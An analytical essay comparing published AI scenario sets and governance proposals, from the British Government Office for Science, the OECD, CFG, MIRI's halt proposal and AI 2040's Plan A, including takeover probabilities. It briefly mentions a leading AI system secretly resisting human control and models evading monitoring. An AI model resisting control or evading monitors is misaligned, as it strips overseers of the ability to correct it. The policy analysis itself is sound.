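In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 and AI causes less disruption than people expected. Progress also slows in Open Frontier, but anyone can download models nearly as good as the best closed ones, and criminals and hostile states use them heavily. In Augmented Growth, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, yet people stay involved in most tasks and unemployment remains stable. AI has the same abilities in Transformation Economy, but it replaces many office workers, and two American companies supply the leading systems. In Take-Off, AI outperforms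 experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and the leading system secretly resists human control.

The Office says that AI progress continues at roughly its present rate in both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, but unemployment reaches recession levels only in Transformation Economy. An analyst who wanted "present trends continue" as a base case would have to choose between the two, and a policy to protect jobs would look far more valuable against Transformation Economy. The Office hopes departments will use the set as "a shared baseline", meaning a common collection of assumptions. The five futures cannot serve as a base case, because they don't provide a single outcome from which to measure what a policy adds.

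The lowest capability score describes more capable AI than it did in the first set. In AI Disappoints, the earlier scenario closest to Slow Burn, AI systems in 2030 struggle with complex reasoning and usually need close human oversight. In Slow Burn, they outperform experts at software engineering and write nearly all code. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, so readers can't compare scores between the two sets. The Office also lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned the earlier AI "Wild West" into Open Frontier. It merged two scenarios about very advanced AI into Take-Off and gave it a safety score of 1, although one of the two had scored 4.

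The British scenarios treat governance mainly as a circumstance created by other states. In Take-Off, for example, the American government and leading American companies form a partnership that controls access to the best systems. But the rule against including British policy is hard to keep. In Augmented Growth, the European Union and the Five Eyes countries, which include Britain, agree on shared safety standards. A department wanting to know what such an agreement would achieve would find it already assumed in the most favourable scenario.

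### What the public made of the first set

The Office tested the first set on members of the public, with help from the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation and the research company Thinks. Thinks recruited 32 people, selected for a range of backgrounds and opinions of AI, in three locations. Each attended two workshops. In the first, held in person, they discussed the relative importance of safety, capability, use and constraints on AI development. They then read summaries of the five scenarios, considered how plausible each was and what risks and opportunities it presented, and discussed their priorities again. In the second workshop, held online, they ranked the risks and opportunities and discussed who should act on them.

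The participants agreed that safety mattered most. They valued constraints, which Thinks defined to include regulation, mainly as a means to safety. They didn't want AI to be so limited that it brought no real benefit, but they were more comfortable giving up capability than safety. Their main worries included mass unemployment, unfair distribution of the gains, and more sophisticated crime. They saw medicine as one of the best opportunities, and they held government and regulators responsible for keeping AI safe and protecting jobs.

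The workshops were small and rushed, as the Government Office for Science acknowledges, and the material emphasised risk. Thinks told participants that more positive futures were plausible, but they had no such scenario to discuss. This can't explain all of the result, since they had expressed more concern than excitement before they saw the scenarios. The bigger problem for anyone ranking pathways is that participants put safety first but never had to say how much growth or liberty they would give up for a stated reduction in risk. Supporters of a conditional slowdown and of an international halt could therefore both claim the participants' backing.

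### The OECD's four speeds

The OECD's 2024 grid combined two goals, safety and inclusion. The OECD's newer scenarios differ in how far AI capabilities advance. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) draws on published research, expert interviews, foresight methods and extrapolated trends to describe four possibilities. If progress stalls, AI in 2030 can do roughly what it could in late 2025, and people still have to prompt and check it closely. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take people hours or days. If it continues, AI completes many professional tasks that might take a person a month. If it accelerates, AI matches or surpasses people at cognitive work generally.

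Each scenario has two variants, because capabilities may advance unevenly. In "Forgetful AI" and "Digital Only AI", for instance, progress continues but with a gap in one area. The paper scores AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and physical manipulation. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. They concluded that the evidence was too weak to rule out any of the four scenarios, and the experts they consulted had little confidence that they could predict the pace of progress.

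This paper is meant to help governments benefit from AI progress and prepare for its effects, and the OECD says it also contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026. The four speeds are suitable for testing a policy that has little influence on AI progress, such as a retraining scheme for office workers. They are much less suitable for testing a slowdown or a halt, which would change the speed itself. For example, an official who tests an international halt in the scenario where progress accelerates has to assume that the halt fails.

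The stall scenario also became outdated quickly. The paper uses information up to October 2025, and by the time it appeared in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, more than double that of Opus 4.5 from November 2025. Progress could still stall before 2030, but at a higher level of capability than the paper describes.

### Morphological analysis

The British sets cover AI governance within a broad factor for global cooperation, while the OECD's scenarios vary AI capabilities. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, made a binding international agreement on AI a separate factor. CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in July 2025, contains five scenarios with two endings each. CFG built them by morphological analysis, a way of generating scenarios from more than two uncertainties. The analyst lists the key factors and the possible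 states of each, then discards combinations of states that cannot occur together.

| Factor | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress | Slow | Steady | Fast |
| Access to the best models | Developers only | Anyone can download them | |
| Relations between leading states | Treaty confining the best models to licensed developers | Open rivalry | |

There are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. A treaty that confines the best models to licensed developers rules out letting anyone download them, whatever the speed of progress, which removes three combinations. The analyst may also think that states would not compete fiercely over a slow-moving technology, which removes two more and leaves seven. The final list doesn't show that the first three were removed because they are contradictory by definition and the other two because this analyst considers them unlikely.

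Analysts usually check pairs of states rather than whole combinations, which quickly become too numerous. Nine yes-or-no factors give 2⁹ = 512 combinations but only 36 pairs of factors, each with four pairs of states, for a total of 144 checks. Ruling out one pair of states removes a quarter of all combinations.

CFG used nine such factors. It began with 25 and dropped those it considered too early in the causal chain, such as a public backlash, or too late, such as job losses. CFG reasoned that job losses depend largely on how much autonomy AI systems gain. This seems too simple, since two of the British scenarios, Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, have the same capability score but very different effects on employment.

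Two of the remaining factors concern governance directly: whether at least 20 countries and regions, including the United States, China and the European Union, agree to restrict the most powerful models, and whether the American and Chinese governments both launch large projects to win a race for AI supremacy. The other seven cover technology and the developers' relative positions. CFG then discarded four combinations of factor states.

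| Discarded combination | CFG's reason | Number removed on its own |
|---|---|---|
| AI cannot speed up AI research threefold; nobody has a reliable way to align very capable AI | Alignment matters less if AI stays less capable | 128 |
| AI cannot speed up AI research threefold; the two governments race | States would not race without such rapid gains | 128 |
| Powerful models are open to download; guardrails prevent large-scale misuse | Misuse is more relevant to policymakers | 128 |
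| One developer leads by a year; the United States leads China by less than a year; no multilateral agreement | The two leads contradict each other | 64 |

Some combinations break more than one rule, so the total removed is less than the sum of the last column. The two rules about AI research allow five of the eight settings of research, alignment and rivalry. The rule about leads allows seven of the eight settings of its three factors, and the rule about open models allows three of four. The ninth factor, whether AI agents are economically useful, can take either state, so 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210 combinations remain.

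Because CFG published its method, two problems with its rules are easy to find. The rule about leads removes a consistent future along with the contradictory ones. If a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone else, there would be a clear front-runner but no American lead, which counts as a lead of less than a year. The rule discards this future unless there is also a multilateral agreement, and CFG's explanation doesn't mention this exclusion. The formula for the rule on open models doesn't match CFG's explanation of it. CFG says it excluded powerful open models *without* large-scale misuse, but the printed formula excludes open models with failed guardrails, which are the futures CFG wanted to keep. Either version leaves 210 combinations.

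CFG then used its judgement to reduce the remaining combinations to about ten. Its starting description of an arms race, for instance, combined automated AI research with a narrow American lead and no treaty. Under the printed rules, 24 of the 210 combinations fit that description. CFG asked whether differences such as the availability of open models would change what a policymaker should do, and merged the combinations where they would not.

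CFG revised the stories again after 20 experts, none directly affiliated with industry, commented on them. CFG had assumed that an arms race would lead to acute conflict, but some of them described a lasting standoff instead, so CFG gave that scenario two endings, Hot War and Multipolar World. The other pairs are A Bright Winter and Decentralised Mayhem, in which AI reaches a plateau; The Agent Economy and Silicon Blackmail, in which large companies dominate; Licensed Utopia and Unstable Pause, in which diplomacy follows a serious AI incident; and The Cognitive Revolution and Loss of Control, in which AI takes off.

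In these scenarios, governance is shaped by events and also shapes them. In the diplomacy scenario, for example, the incident causes growth in computing power for training to slow markedly, and the paired endings, Licensed Utopia and Hot War, show that diplomacy can go well or badly. But the endings don't isolate the effect of an agreement, because they differ in the treaty, the rivalry and much else.

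### Is none of them business as usual?

CFG says that none of its scenarios represents business as usual. This is correct for one important trend, the growth in computing power used to train frontier models. Hobbs and colleagues report that this computing power has more than quadrupled each year since 2010. Even in CFG's take-off scenario, it grows by a factor of 3.5 a year at first and more slowly later. The other scenarios start at between 2.5 and 3.25. A projection that extended the past trend would therefore fall outside CFG's set of scenarios.

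The claim is less convincing when applied to society and politics. In the plateau scenario, AI settles into useful but narrow applications, which breaks the trend in AI but could leave most other things much as they were. In the large-company scenario, progress is steady and moderate, and regulatory uncertainty slows developers without stopping them. An official in 2025 could reasonably have read this as current arrangements continuing.

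The absence of a business-as-usual scenario is also partly a result of the method. When CFG published the set in 2025, AI could not speed up AI research threefold and nobody had a reliable way to align very capable systems. CFG removed this combination, the first in its table of discarded states, as less relevant to policy, but did not call it impossible. The plateau scenario partly restores it. Still, because the set's rules exclude the present state of two key factors, the set is poor evidence that the present cannot continue.

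The claim is best read as a plausible warning that every course AI might take would require governments to adapt. A reference scenario is still needed, because a legislator considering a licensing law has to know what would happen without it, and none of the ten endings is meant to show that.

### For and against leaving futures unranked

Not ranking scenarios by probability avoids false precision. CFG considered giving likelihoods but decided that policymakers would learn more from the decisions leading to each future. If experts say they cannot predict the pace of AI progress, a figure such as 23 per cent for an acceleration would suggest knowledge that nobody has. The Government Office for Science goes further, holding that more data cannot resolve this kind of uncertainty. But three years of new evidence led it to raise the bottom of its own range, which suggests otherwise. Authors who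 dislike exact figures could also give wide ranges, or at least say which scenarios would surprise them.

Not ranking scenarios by desirability serves a different purpose. It keeps disputed values out of a document that many people have to use. A finance ministry may care most about growth and an interior ministry about crime. If the Office had declared one future best, a department with other priorities might have ignored the whole set. Neutrality also lets ministers from different parties use the same scenarios.

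The strongest argument against this neutrality is that choosing the scenarios already expresses values. CFG left out scenarios in which powerful open models exist without large-scale misuse, even though it did not consider them unlikely. Readers therefore see such models only causing harm, and may conclude that governments should restrict them. The names of the endings also influence readers, since few people would choose Decentralised Mayhem over A Bright Winter. In the British set, Augmented Growth has the same AI capability as Transformation Economy but better security, more cooperation, wider access and fewer job losses, so most readers will prefer it even without a recommendation.

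Reading several sets corrects only part of this bias, because some of the same people helped make them. Hamish Hobbs drafted the OECD paper, advised on the British scenarios and contributed to CFG's. One sentence about robots is nearly identical in the OECD and British texts. CFG's experts included two members of the group behind *AI 2027* and three people from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank that published its own national security scenarios in 2026. Consulting the best-known specialists is sensible, but this overlap means that if all the sets leave out a possibility, that is only weak evidence that it can be ignored.

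Users also end up ranking the futures themselves. The Government Office for Science asks officials which scenario is "best" for Britain and how their work could bring it about, and recommends backcasting from a preferred future as one of three ways to use the set. Officials who do this are using an exploratory set to build a normative scenario. It is reasonable to leave the ranking to them, provided that they state the values they used.

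Britain's health department later adopted what was in effect a base case for capability. It assumed that AI would become highly capable, kept Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off, and dropped the two scenarios in which progress slows. It argued that what matters for health and care is how Britain uses and governs advanced AI, not whether such AI will exist. This base case needs the same support as any other. A plan to meet staff shortages with AI could fail because progress slows, and testing it against the three remaining scenarios would not reveal that weakness. A plan that works only in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy would succeed in two scenarios out of three instead of two out of five.

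## Two studies that recommend a pathway

Unlike the British and European scenario sets, which leave officials to choose between futures, two other studies compare several responses to advanced AI and recommend one. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favour an international halt. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends a treaty between the United States and China that would delay superintelligence by ten years without stopping AI development altogether. Both teams expect superintelligence soon and think a race towards it would probably end in disaster. They disagree mainly about how long a slowdown must last and whether governments could sustain it for that long.

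### Four responses to advanced AI

Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher are on the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit concerned with the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. They wrote their paper for the team, not the whole institute. Most of it consists of about 400 research questions, sorted by four ways the world might respond to AI. They judge each response by four risks: people could lose control of AI, someone could misuse it to cause a catastrophe, great powers could go to war over it, or a terrible outcome could become permanent, such as a global dictatorship.

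Under the light-touch response, companies develop AI and governments rarely intervene, except perhaps to help protect models from theft. This is the paper's nearest equivalent to a base case, because Barnett and Scher consider it similar to the present. It could go well only if companies kept their models out of foreign hands and slowed down when they saw danger, and if defences kept pace with new weapons. Barnett and Scher don't expect any of these conditions to hold. They think foreign states will steal the models and developers will release very capable ones for anyone to download. They also doubt that investing in defensive technology, the idea behind the Foresight Institute's d/acc pathway, would be enough, since biological weapons seem much easier to make than to defend against. In their account, the light-touch response has no successful end state. They expect governments to get more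 involved once AI matters to armies and economies, which would turn this pathway into another one.

In the US national project, the American government secures its companies, restricts exports and then takes charge of a race to superintelligence. The project first automates AI research, so that AI systems improve their successors. If the resulting superintelligence did what its developers intended, the United States could shut down rival projects and perhaps force other countries into an American-led order. The project has to keep its lead, avoid war, prevent theft, control rapidly improving AI, turn a technical advantage into power over other states, and prevent anyone from seizing that power at home. Barnett and Scher give no probabilities, but having to meet all six conditions is a weakness in itself. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being met, given success in the earlier ones, the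 project would have about a 26 per cent chance of success.

In the third response, the United States and China each threaten to sabotage the other's AI projects, so neither dares to go too far. This resembles "mutual assured AI malfunction", a form of deterrence that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues described in 2025. Each state must be able to see what the other is doing and stop it before it gains a decisive advantage. Developers' security therefore has to keep out terrorists but not a rival government. Monitoring and sabotage are possible for now because AI depends on large data centres, which are hard to hide and easy to damage, but it may not always need them. Sabotage could also start a war. Barnett and Scher suspect that keeping the arrangement stable would require such close cooperation between states that it would end up resembling an inspection treaty.

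Barnett and Scher recommend an off switch and a halt. The off switch is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. The halt is the decision to use that capacity for a moratorium on frontier AI, possibly for decades, until researchers have good reason to think that development can safely continue. States would need to agree that the danger is serious, know where the specialised chips are, and check that nobody uses them for forbidden work. States might fail at any of these, or succeed and then abuse the off switch for authoritarian ends, although Barnett and Scher believe that careful design and shared enforcement would reduce the risk of abuse. They admit that a halt is "not a complete strategy". A single international project, like the physics laboratory CERN, could follow it, but they mostly leave the question of what comes next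 for later.

### Which premises lead to the halt

Barnett and Scher rate each response on their four risks:

| Response | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The halt does at least as well as every alternative on each of the four risks, so it comes first or joint first however a reader weights them. This would hold even if alignment proved easy and the first column were dropped. But the ratings cover only risks. Barnett and Scher mention elsewhere that a halt would be difficult to achieve and would delay the benefits of AI, while the light-touch response is easy and brings quick economic gains. If they had also rated benefits or feasibility, the halt would no longer lead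 or tie on every criterion, and readers would need weights to choose a pathway.

The argument for accepting these drawbacks has roughly five premises:

1. Companies will probably build AI that far surpasses people within years or decades.
2. Nobody knows how to align such AI, and finding out may take decades.
3. Superintelligence that nobody has aligned would probably cause human extinction.
4. Only a halt would provide enough time.
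5. States could build an off switch and enforce a halt.

The second premise matters most because it explains why the halt has to be so long. If alignment needed only two more years of research, a leading project could perhaps pause for two years and then continue. Barnett and Scher state this premise as background and refer readers to other work for the arguments. They name the comparison of cooperative development, strategic advantage and a global moratorium as one of their closest predecessors. That comparison favoured the moratorium only if alignment was very hard or timelines were extremely short. Barnett and Scher assume from the start that alignment is very hard, so their choice of a moratorium is unsurprising.

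The fourth premise depends on rating both pathways on the same basis. The low ratings for the halt seem to assume that it works, while the high ratings for the national project include the ways it could go wrong. A halt that the United States observed and China secretly evaded might leave the world at greater risk of both war and loss of control. The ratings are therefore better evidence of the value of a successful halt than of a failed attempt. The paper itself treats the fifth premise as uncertain, since one of its most important research questions is whether governments can control AI by controlling chips.

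A legislator needs to believe much less to support building the off switch than to support using it now. She only has to think that the world might one day need to stop AI development, and that being able to do so is worth the cost and the risk of abuse. She can believe that alignment is probably easy and still want the off switch for use against terrorists or a rogue developer. Barnett and Scher recognise that the political will for a halt does not exist, and they mainly ask governments to preserve the option.

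### The treaty in AI 2040

Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *AI 2040*. The AI Futures Project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction, although its authors think it plausible enough to aim for. In the base case, superintelligence arrives in 2030. In the recommended future, called Plan A, governments delay it until 2040. According to *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide for business readers, the base case reflects Larsen's view at the start of the project that there were roughly even odds of AI developing that fast or faster. Kokotajlo expected somewhat faster progress.

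In the story, AI dominates the 2028 American presidential election. In 2029 the new president proposes a joint slowdown, and China accepts. The two governments don't trust each other, so they start with hardware, which is easier to track than software because only a few factories make advanced AI chips and the data centres that use them are hard to hide. Chip makers and data centre owners declare their large sales and purchases, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and inspectors visit the sites. Companies may still run existing models but must stop training new ones, and the governments install devices in each other's data centres to check that they comply.

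By the end of the year, each government is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of AI computing power. Hamamoto reports that companies must account for their chips if they own more than 0.001 per cent of the world's total, equivalent to about 2,800 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so 1 per cent would be equivalent to about 2.8 million. Scott Alexander, in *Introducing Plan A*, gives a slightly different estimate, that the governments can trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Alexander, who helped to write the scenario but is not one of its named authors, reports the team's calculation that a secret project using the other 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip, but the treaty can prevent a secret project from gaining that advantage only for a limited time.

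Training resumes in 2030 under four principles. Governments slow AI down whenever they need more time to be confident of its safety. Developers publish almost all their research, though what people do with the finished models stays private. Many companies in many countries get access to advanced AI. Finally, governments prefer progress they can reverse, so they steer developers towards using more computing power instead of inventing better algorithms, because they can switch off a data centre but cannot make people forget an algorithm.

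The second principle, "total research transparency", lets rival companies and independent researchers examine how a model was trained and look for signs that someone has given it secret loyalties. It would also remove much of the profit from inventing new algorithms. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the AI Futures Project team's reply to a Google DeepMind policy specialist, calls this "a feature, not a bug", because the team most wants to limit algorithmic progress.

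In 2035 AI equals or surpasses the best human experts in every field, and the governments stop increasing its capabilities for about five years. Huge numbers of these systems work on alignment in guarded data centres, watched by people and other AI systems because nobody yet knows whether they are trustworthy. By 2040 the governments are confident enough to hand AI some of their most dangerous powers. In Alexander's example, presidents still make everyday decisions, but an aligned AI controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. The governments then resume increasing AI's capabilities towards superintelligence.

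Two further parts of the plan attracted much of the ridicule. In the first, the United States builds its new data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada, where the rival's forces could threaten them. This is meant to discourage cheating, because a government that broke the treaty would have to destroy its own chips or lose them. In the second, American output grows by about 50 per cent in 2032, and fees on computing power and robots pay for a citizen's dividend. The dividend rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035 in Alexander's July introduction, and from $45,000 in 2032 to about $1 million in 2035 in Hamamoto's account, which uses the October version. Such large differences after a few months suggest that readers should ignore the exact figures, which the authors themselves are unsure of.

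### Plans B, C, D and S

*AI 2040* also outlines what the United States might do instead in 2029. Under Plan B, the country merges its main developers into one project and sabotages Chinese AI development, hoping to use the longer lead for safety work. Under Plan C, the leading American company uses some of its lead for safety work. A variant called C+ adds domestic regulation. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Under Plan S, frontier development stops for at least a few years.

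Lifland estimated how five of these six options would turn out, and Hamamoto reproduces the estimates. The third column gives the time between AI that can automate programming and AI capable of taking over the world. The last column gives the range of probabilities that five of the authors assigned to each plan happening.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time available | Chance of avoiding AI takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance of happening |
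|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Agrees a verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B | Sabotages China's AI projects | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+ | Regulates its own developers | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C | Relies on the leading company to slow down | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
| D | Races | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D. His percentages assume that the United States attempts a plan starting in early 2029, and they cover better and worse ways of carrying it out. They therefore account for failed attempts, unlike the ratings for the halt. A separate column estimates how likely each plan is to be adopted. The authors like Plan A best but consider it one of the least likely to be adopted.

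If campaigners moved one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the chance of a great future would rise by 0.32 points, because that chance is 42% under Plan A and 10% under Plan D. Moving the same amount from Plan D to C+ would raise it by 0.15 points. On Lifland's figures, working for Plan A is therefore better unless domestic regulation is more than about twice as easy to promote. A treaty could well be more than twice as hard to get as a domestic law, so someone who accepts every number in the table might still reasonably spend this year on regulation.

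The authors reject Plan D because it leaves about a year for work that they think needs much longer. Plan C adds only a few months, and in their story the leading company soon resumes because its competitors are catching up. They have mixed feelings about Plan B. It could provide more time, but it risks war, and a government might carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown.

Lifland's table omits Plan S, so no comparable estimates support choosing Plan A over a shutdown. One author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A". The same discussion includes an admission that the alternatives got less detail than the main scenario and that their stories end ambiguously. Readers therefore cannot tell whether a shutdown would look better or worse if it were worked out in the same detail.

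### What happens next?

The authors used a test they had described nine months earlier in the AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025). Under this test, someone who proposes a policy should write a plausible story in which the policy makes the world better. At each point, the writer asks what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor is already doing what best serves its interests, given what the others are doing. If an actor ignores its incentives, the writer has to explain why.

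A rule that developers must slow down once a model evades their monitoring gives them a reason not to look for evasion, because they lose money if they find it. A writer who notices this will add independent testers, and then has to ask who pays them and what they can do if a company refuses to let them in.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of making developers legally liable for harm, which many people support. At the branching point of *AI 2027*, a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and the prospect of a lawsuit hardly affects whether the American company keeps using its suspect AI system, because a court might never get the chance to hear the case. The test also changed the team's own plan. They wanted the United States and China to pause before AI surpassed human programmers, but realised that much of the technology for verifying a pause did not exist, so they added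 an emergency programme to develop it.

A policy can pass the test and still be bad. The team compares the test to asking a builder for a blueprint, which helps exclude bad bids but doesn't settle who gets the contract. They also concede that a story doesn't show how sure its author is of each part, and that detail can make an outcome seem more likely than it is. These problems are serious when comparing plans, because one plan may seem the most realistic only because its story is the most detailed.

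*AI 2040* relaxes the feasibility test for America only. In Alexander's description, America has extra foresight and "makes only good choices", while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits them. This is a sensible way to advise the American government, because an adviser has to suppose that the client might follow the advice. *AI 2040* therefore assumes one part of feasibility, that America tries, and examines the other, whether it would succeed.

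But the exception covers more than a single decision to try. The treaty starts in 2029 and has to last until 2040, through the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. If each election had an 80 per cent chance of producing an administration that kept to the plan, the treaty would have a 64 per cent chance of surviving both. The story also depends on Congress, regulators and companies making good decisions for eleven years. Lifland's 72 per cent is better evidence about the plan than the story's happy ending, because his range of implementations allows for some American mistakes.

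### Aims and predictions in one story

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who commented on drafts of the plan, criticised its presentation in his essay "Selective Optimism". According to thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo calls the scenario an optimistic forecast and objects that readers can't tell which parts are goals and which are included for realism. Krier made a similar complaint about scenarios in general.

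Larsen answered Ngo by pointing to a supplement, "Plan A Assumptions", that separates the aspirations from the realistic parts. In a more apologetic response to Krier, the team says it wishes it "could have done better here" and considers the problem inherent in the format, but argues that ordinary policy papers are worse because they let writers avoid saying anything definite about the future.

The supplement helps, but a reader of the story alone could still draw the wrong conclusion. In the story, people outside the United States receive a tiny fraction of the American dividend. Hamamoto points out that the authors consider this a concession to politics and don't think it is fair. A reader could mistake it for a recommendation and think worse of their values, or mistake the American dividend for a forecast and think worse of their judgement. A label beside each such passage would be more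 useful than a separate document that many readers will never open. The recommendation itself has the same problem. Ngo would prefer a slower transfer of power to AI than the story describes, and thezvi says the authors would too, so even the date in the title is not exactly what they want.

### A shutdown instead

Nate Soares of MIRI called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that Plan A would work as written. Thezvi quotes his reason: "Humans working with AIs on alignment are likely to converge on wrong answers." He thinks the right answer is probably to abandon anything like modern methods of building AI, which people who had come so far would refuse to accept. He sees some hope in Plan A because it might produce evidence that persuades leaders to switch to Plan S.

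In a discussion of *AI 2040*, one of its authors accepted part of this, agreeing that it might be very difficult to make AI systems good enough at philosophy to be trusted with such questions. The author also wished the team had thought about it more carefully. The reply is that Plan A gives many people years of access to AI of roughly human ability, so they have time to notice mistakes. Soares could answer that more time doesn't help if everyone relies on AI systems that share the same mistake.

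The main argument against Plan S is that a shutdown would not last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for a few decades before New START expired in 2026, and the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. Meanwhile, chips and algorithms would improve until someone could train dangerous AI on equipment small enough to hide. A shutdown would also offer governments no dividends or medical advances to keep them interested.

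How much this matters depends on how fragile treaties are. If any treaty has a 3 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it has a 72 per cent chance of lasting the 11 years that Plan A needs, but only a 40 per cent chance of lasting 30 years. If Plan A has a 50 per cent chance of solving alignment while its treaty holds, a 30-year shutdown would need about an 89 per cent chance of solving it while its own treaty holds to do as well. With a 1 per cent annual chance of collapse, the shutdown would need only about a 61 per cent chance. Soares thinks that Plan A's chance is far below 50 per cent, which would make a shutdown preferable in either case. The calculation assumes that both treaties are equally fragile, although a complete ban might be easier to check and harder to keep popular.

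In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario proposed an intermediate plan that would heavily restrict the supply of chips while letting algorithms improve. The contributor thought this could gain 15 to 30 years in many circumstances and considered it competitive with the published plan. Analysts could therefore compare treaties across the full range of lengths, but neither study does this.

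### Readers who reject the premise

Timothy B. Lee, a technology journalist, found the scenario so implausible that he did not know where to begin. Thezvi quotes him as saying there is "an epistemic chasm" between people who think superintelligence implies "near-omnipotence" and those, like him, who don't. He adds that each side finds the other baffling.

The plan's supporters do not try to persuade Lee that a treaty would be worthwhile even if superintelligence is not coming soon. Thezvi thinks anyone who doubts that it is coming soon should oppose Plan A and say so. Alexander writes that if AI will only bring a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, "then I'm wrong about everything". This answer is fair, but it makes the recommendation depend on a forecast that many of the intended readers reject.

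Some critics accept the forecast of AI capabilities but reject the predicted consequences. A commenter on the response to Krier argued that one can believe in superintelligence without expecting it to transform the economy very quickly, and that people who disagree about this usually agree about its raw capabilities but not about what it could do with them in the world. One of the response's authors replied that such disagreements usually turn out to be about capabilities. That may often be true, but believing in superintelligence and expecting rapid economic change support different policies. Someone who expects very capable AI to spread slowly has less reason to share out vast profits in 2033, but still has every reason to worry about losing control of it.

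Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum and a leading advocate of d/acc, doesn't know which side is right. He suggests agreeing in advance on signs of serious trouble, such as unemployment above 25 per cent. If enough of them appeared within a set time, the sceptics would become more open to a slowdown. Each side could accept the bargain because it expects to be proved right. This resembles the conditional slowdown, but uses signs from society as well as tests of AI models. Thezvi likes the idea in theory but asks who would make such an agreement and why anyone would keep it, when people have so often ignored earlier warning signs. A statute could partly solve this by making the slowdown automatic. The signs would also have to appear early enough, because by the time a quarter of workers had lost their jobs, AI might be too advanced for a pause to help much.

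### American and Chinese politics

In the scenario, China would sign because by 2029 it is losing the race and worries about unemployment, rogue AI and what America might do with superintelligence. Alexander concludes that "an enforced tie would be in their favor". This argument from incentives is better than simply assuming goodwill.

However, if a tie suits China because China is behind, it requires the United States to give up a lead, and the United States is the one country whose good behaviour the story assumes. Several critics whom thezvi discusses think no deal is possible, because China would accept equality but not permanent inferiority, and the United States would insist on staying ahead. Thezvi finds the criticism serious, but replies that many agreements looked impossible until governments signed them, and that more powerful AI would increase what both sides gain from a deal.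 This shows only that a treaty is possible, and the authors' own estimate of 3 to 15 per cent already reflects most of the doubt.

China could also sign the treaty and cheat. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog argued that this would be a win for China whatever happened to its secret project, because the treaty would slow the Americans down. The team calculates that such a project would need more than a decade, which answers part of the objection, but slowing the Americans would benefit China from the first day. The commenter also described the plan as America giving up some of its lead for several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat a little and eventually leave. That is probably a better case for Plan A than the one in the story, because it works even if China is dishonest, as long as the alignment research produces something useful before the treaty ends.

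A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement noticed that the American government never takes over the AI companies in the story, even though voters are frightened and politicians compete to propose dramatic measures. The reader doubted that a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands. The equilibrium test should have caught this omission, because a takeover could be popular and the government has legal powers that could support one.

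Ramez Naam objects that Plan A would restrict liberty. He grants that its authors want to prevent authoritarian rule but calls the proposals "profoundly authoritarian". He compares the plan with a future in which AI advances freely and nothing goes badly wrong. Plan A would certainly mean less liberty than that, but its authors don't think that future is available. Krier fears that a state could use the monitoring equipment for repression. The response to Krier is that the American government can already see what happens in data centres if it wants to, and that Plan A would let the public and other governments see it too. A commenter replied that using such powers today would do the government great political damage and might fail in court. This is a reasonable objection, because a permanent inspection system would make the use of those powers routine rather than exceptional.

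### If only part of it happens

Greenblatt, one of the six authors, doesn't expect governments to adopt Plan A but thinks it is worth promoting anyway. In a comment that thezvi reproduces, he calls it "reasonably robust to partial or lower-quality implementation" and expects worse versions to lead to better ones. He regards verification and very strong transparency as the core of the plan. If he is right, the low chance of full adoption matters much less, because a failed attempt would still leave the world better off than the race.

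Some parts clearly fit his claim. A reliable register of large chip purchases would be useful to both governments even if they never agreed on anything else, and either could start one at home. Equipment that verifies what a data centre is doing would make later offers to pause more credible. Other parts could do harm if adopted alone, such as a pause without verification, which would penalise whichever country complied.

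Total research transparency is the most doubtful part to adopt first. If developers published their algorithms before governments had traced the chips, a secret project could use the best methods for free. A commenter in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that even with the chips under control, open research could lead to an algorithm so efficient that it runs on ordinary hardware. One author replied that secrecy also makes it harder for the public to judge the risks. Another participant pointed out that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of such an algorithm, either could run it in secret. Publication is also the only step that nobody can reverse, which fits poorly with the proposal's own principle of reversibility.

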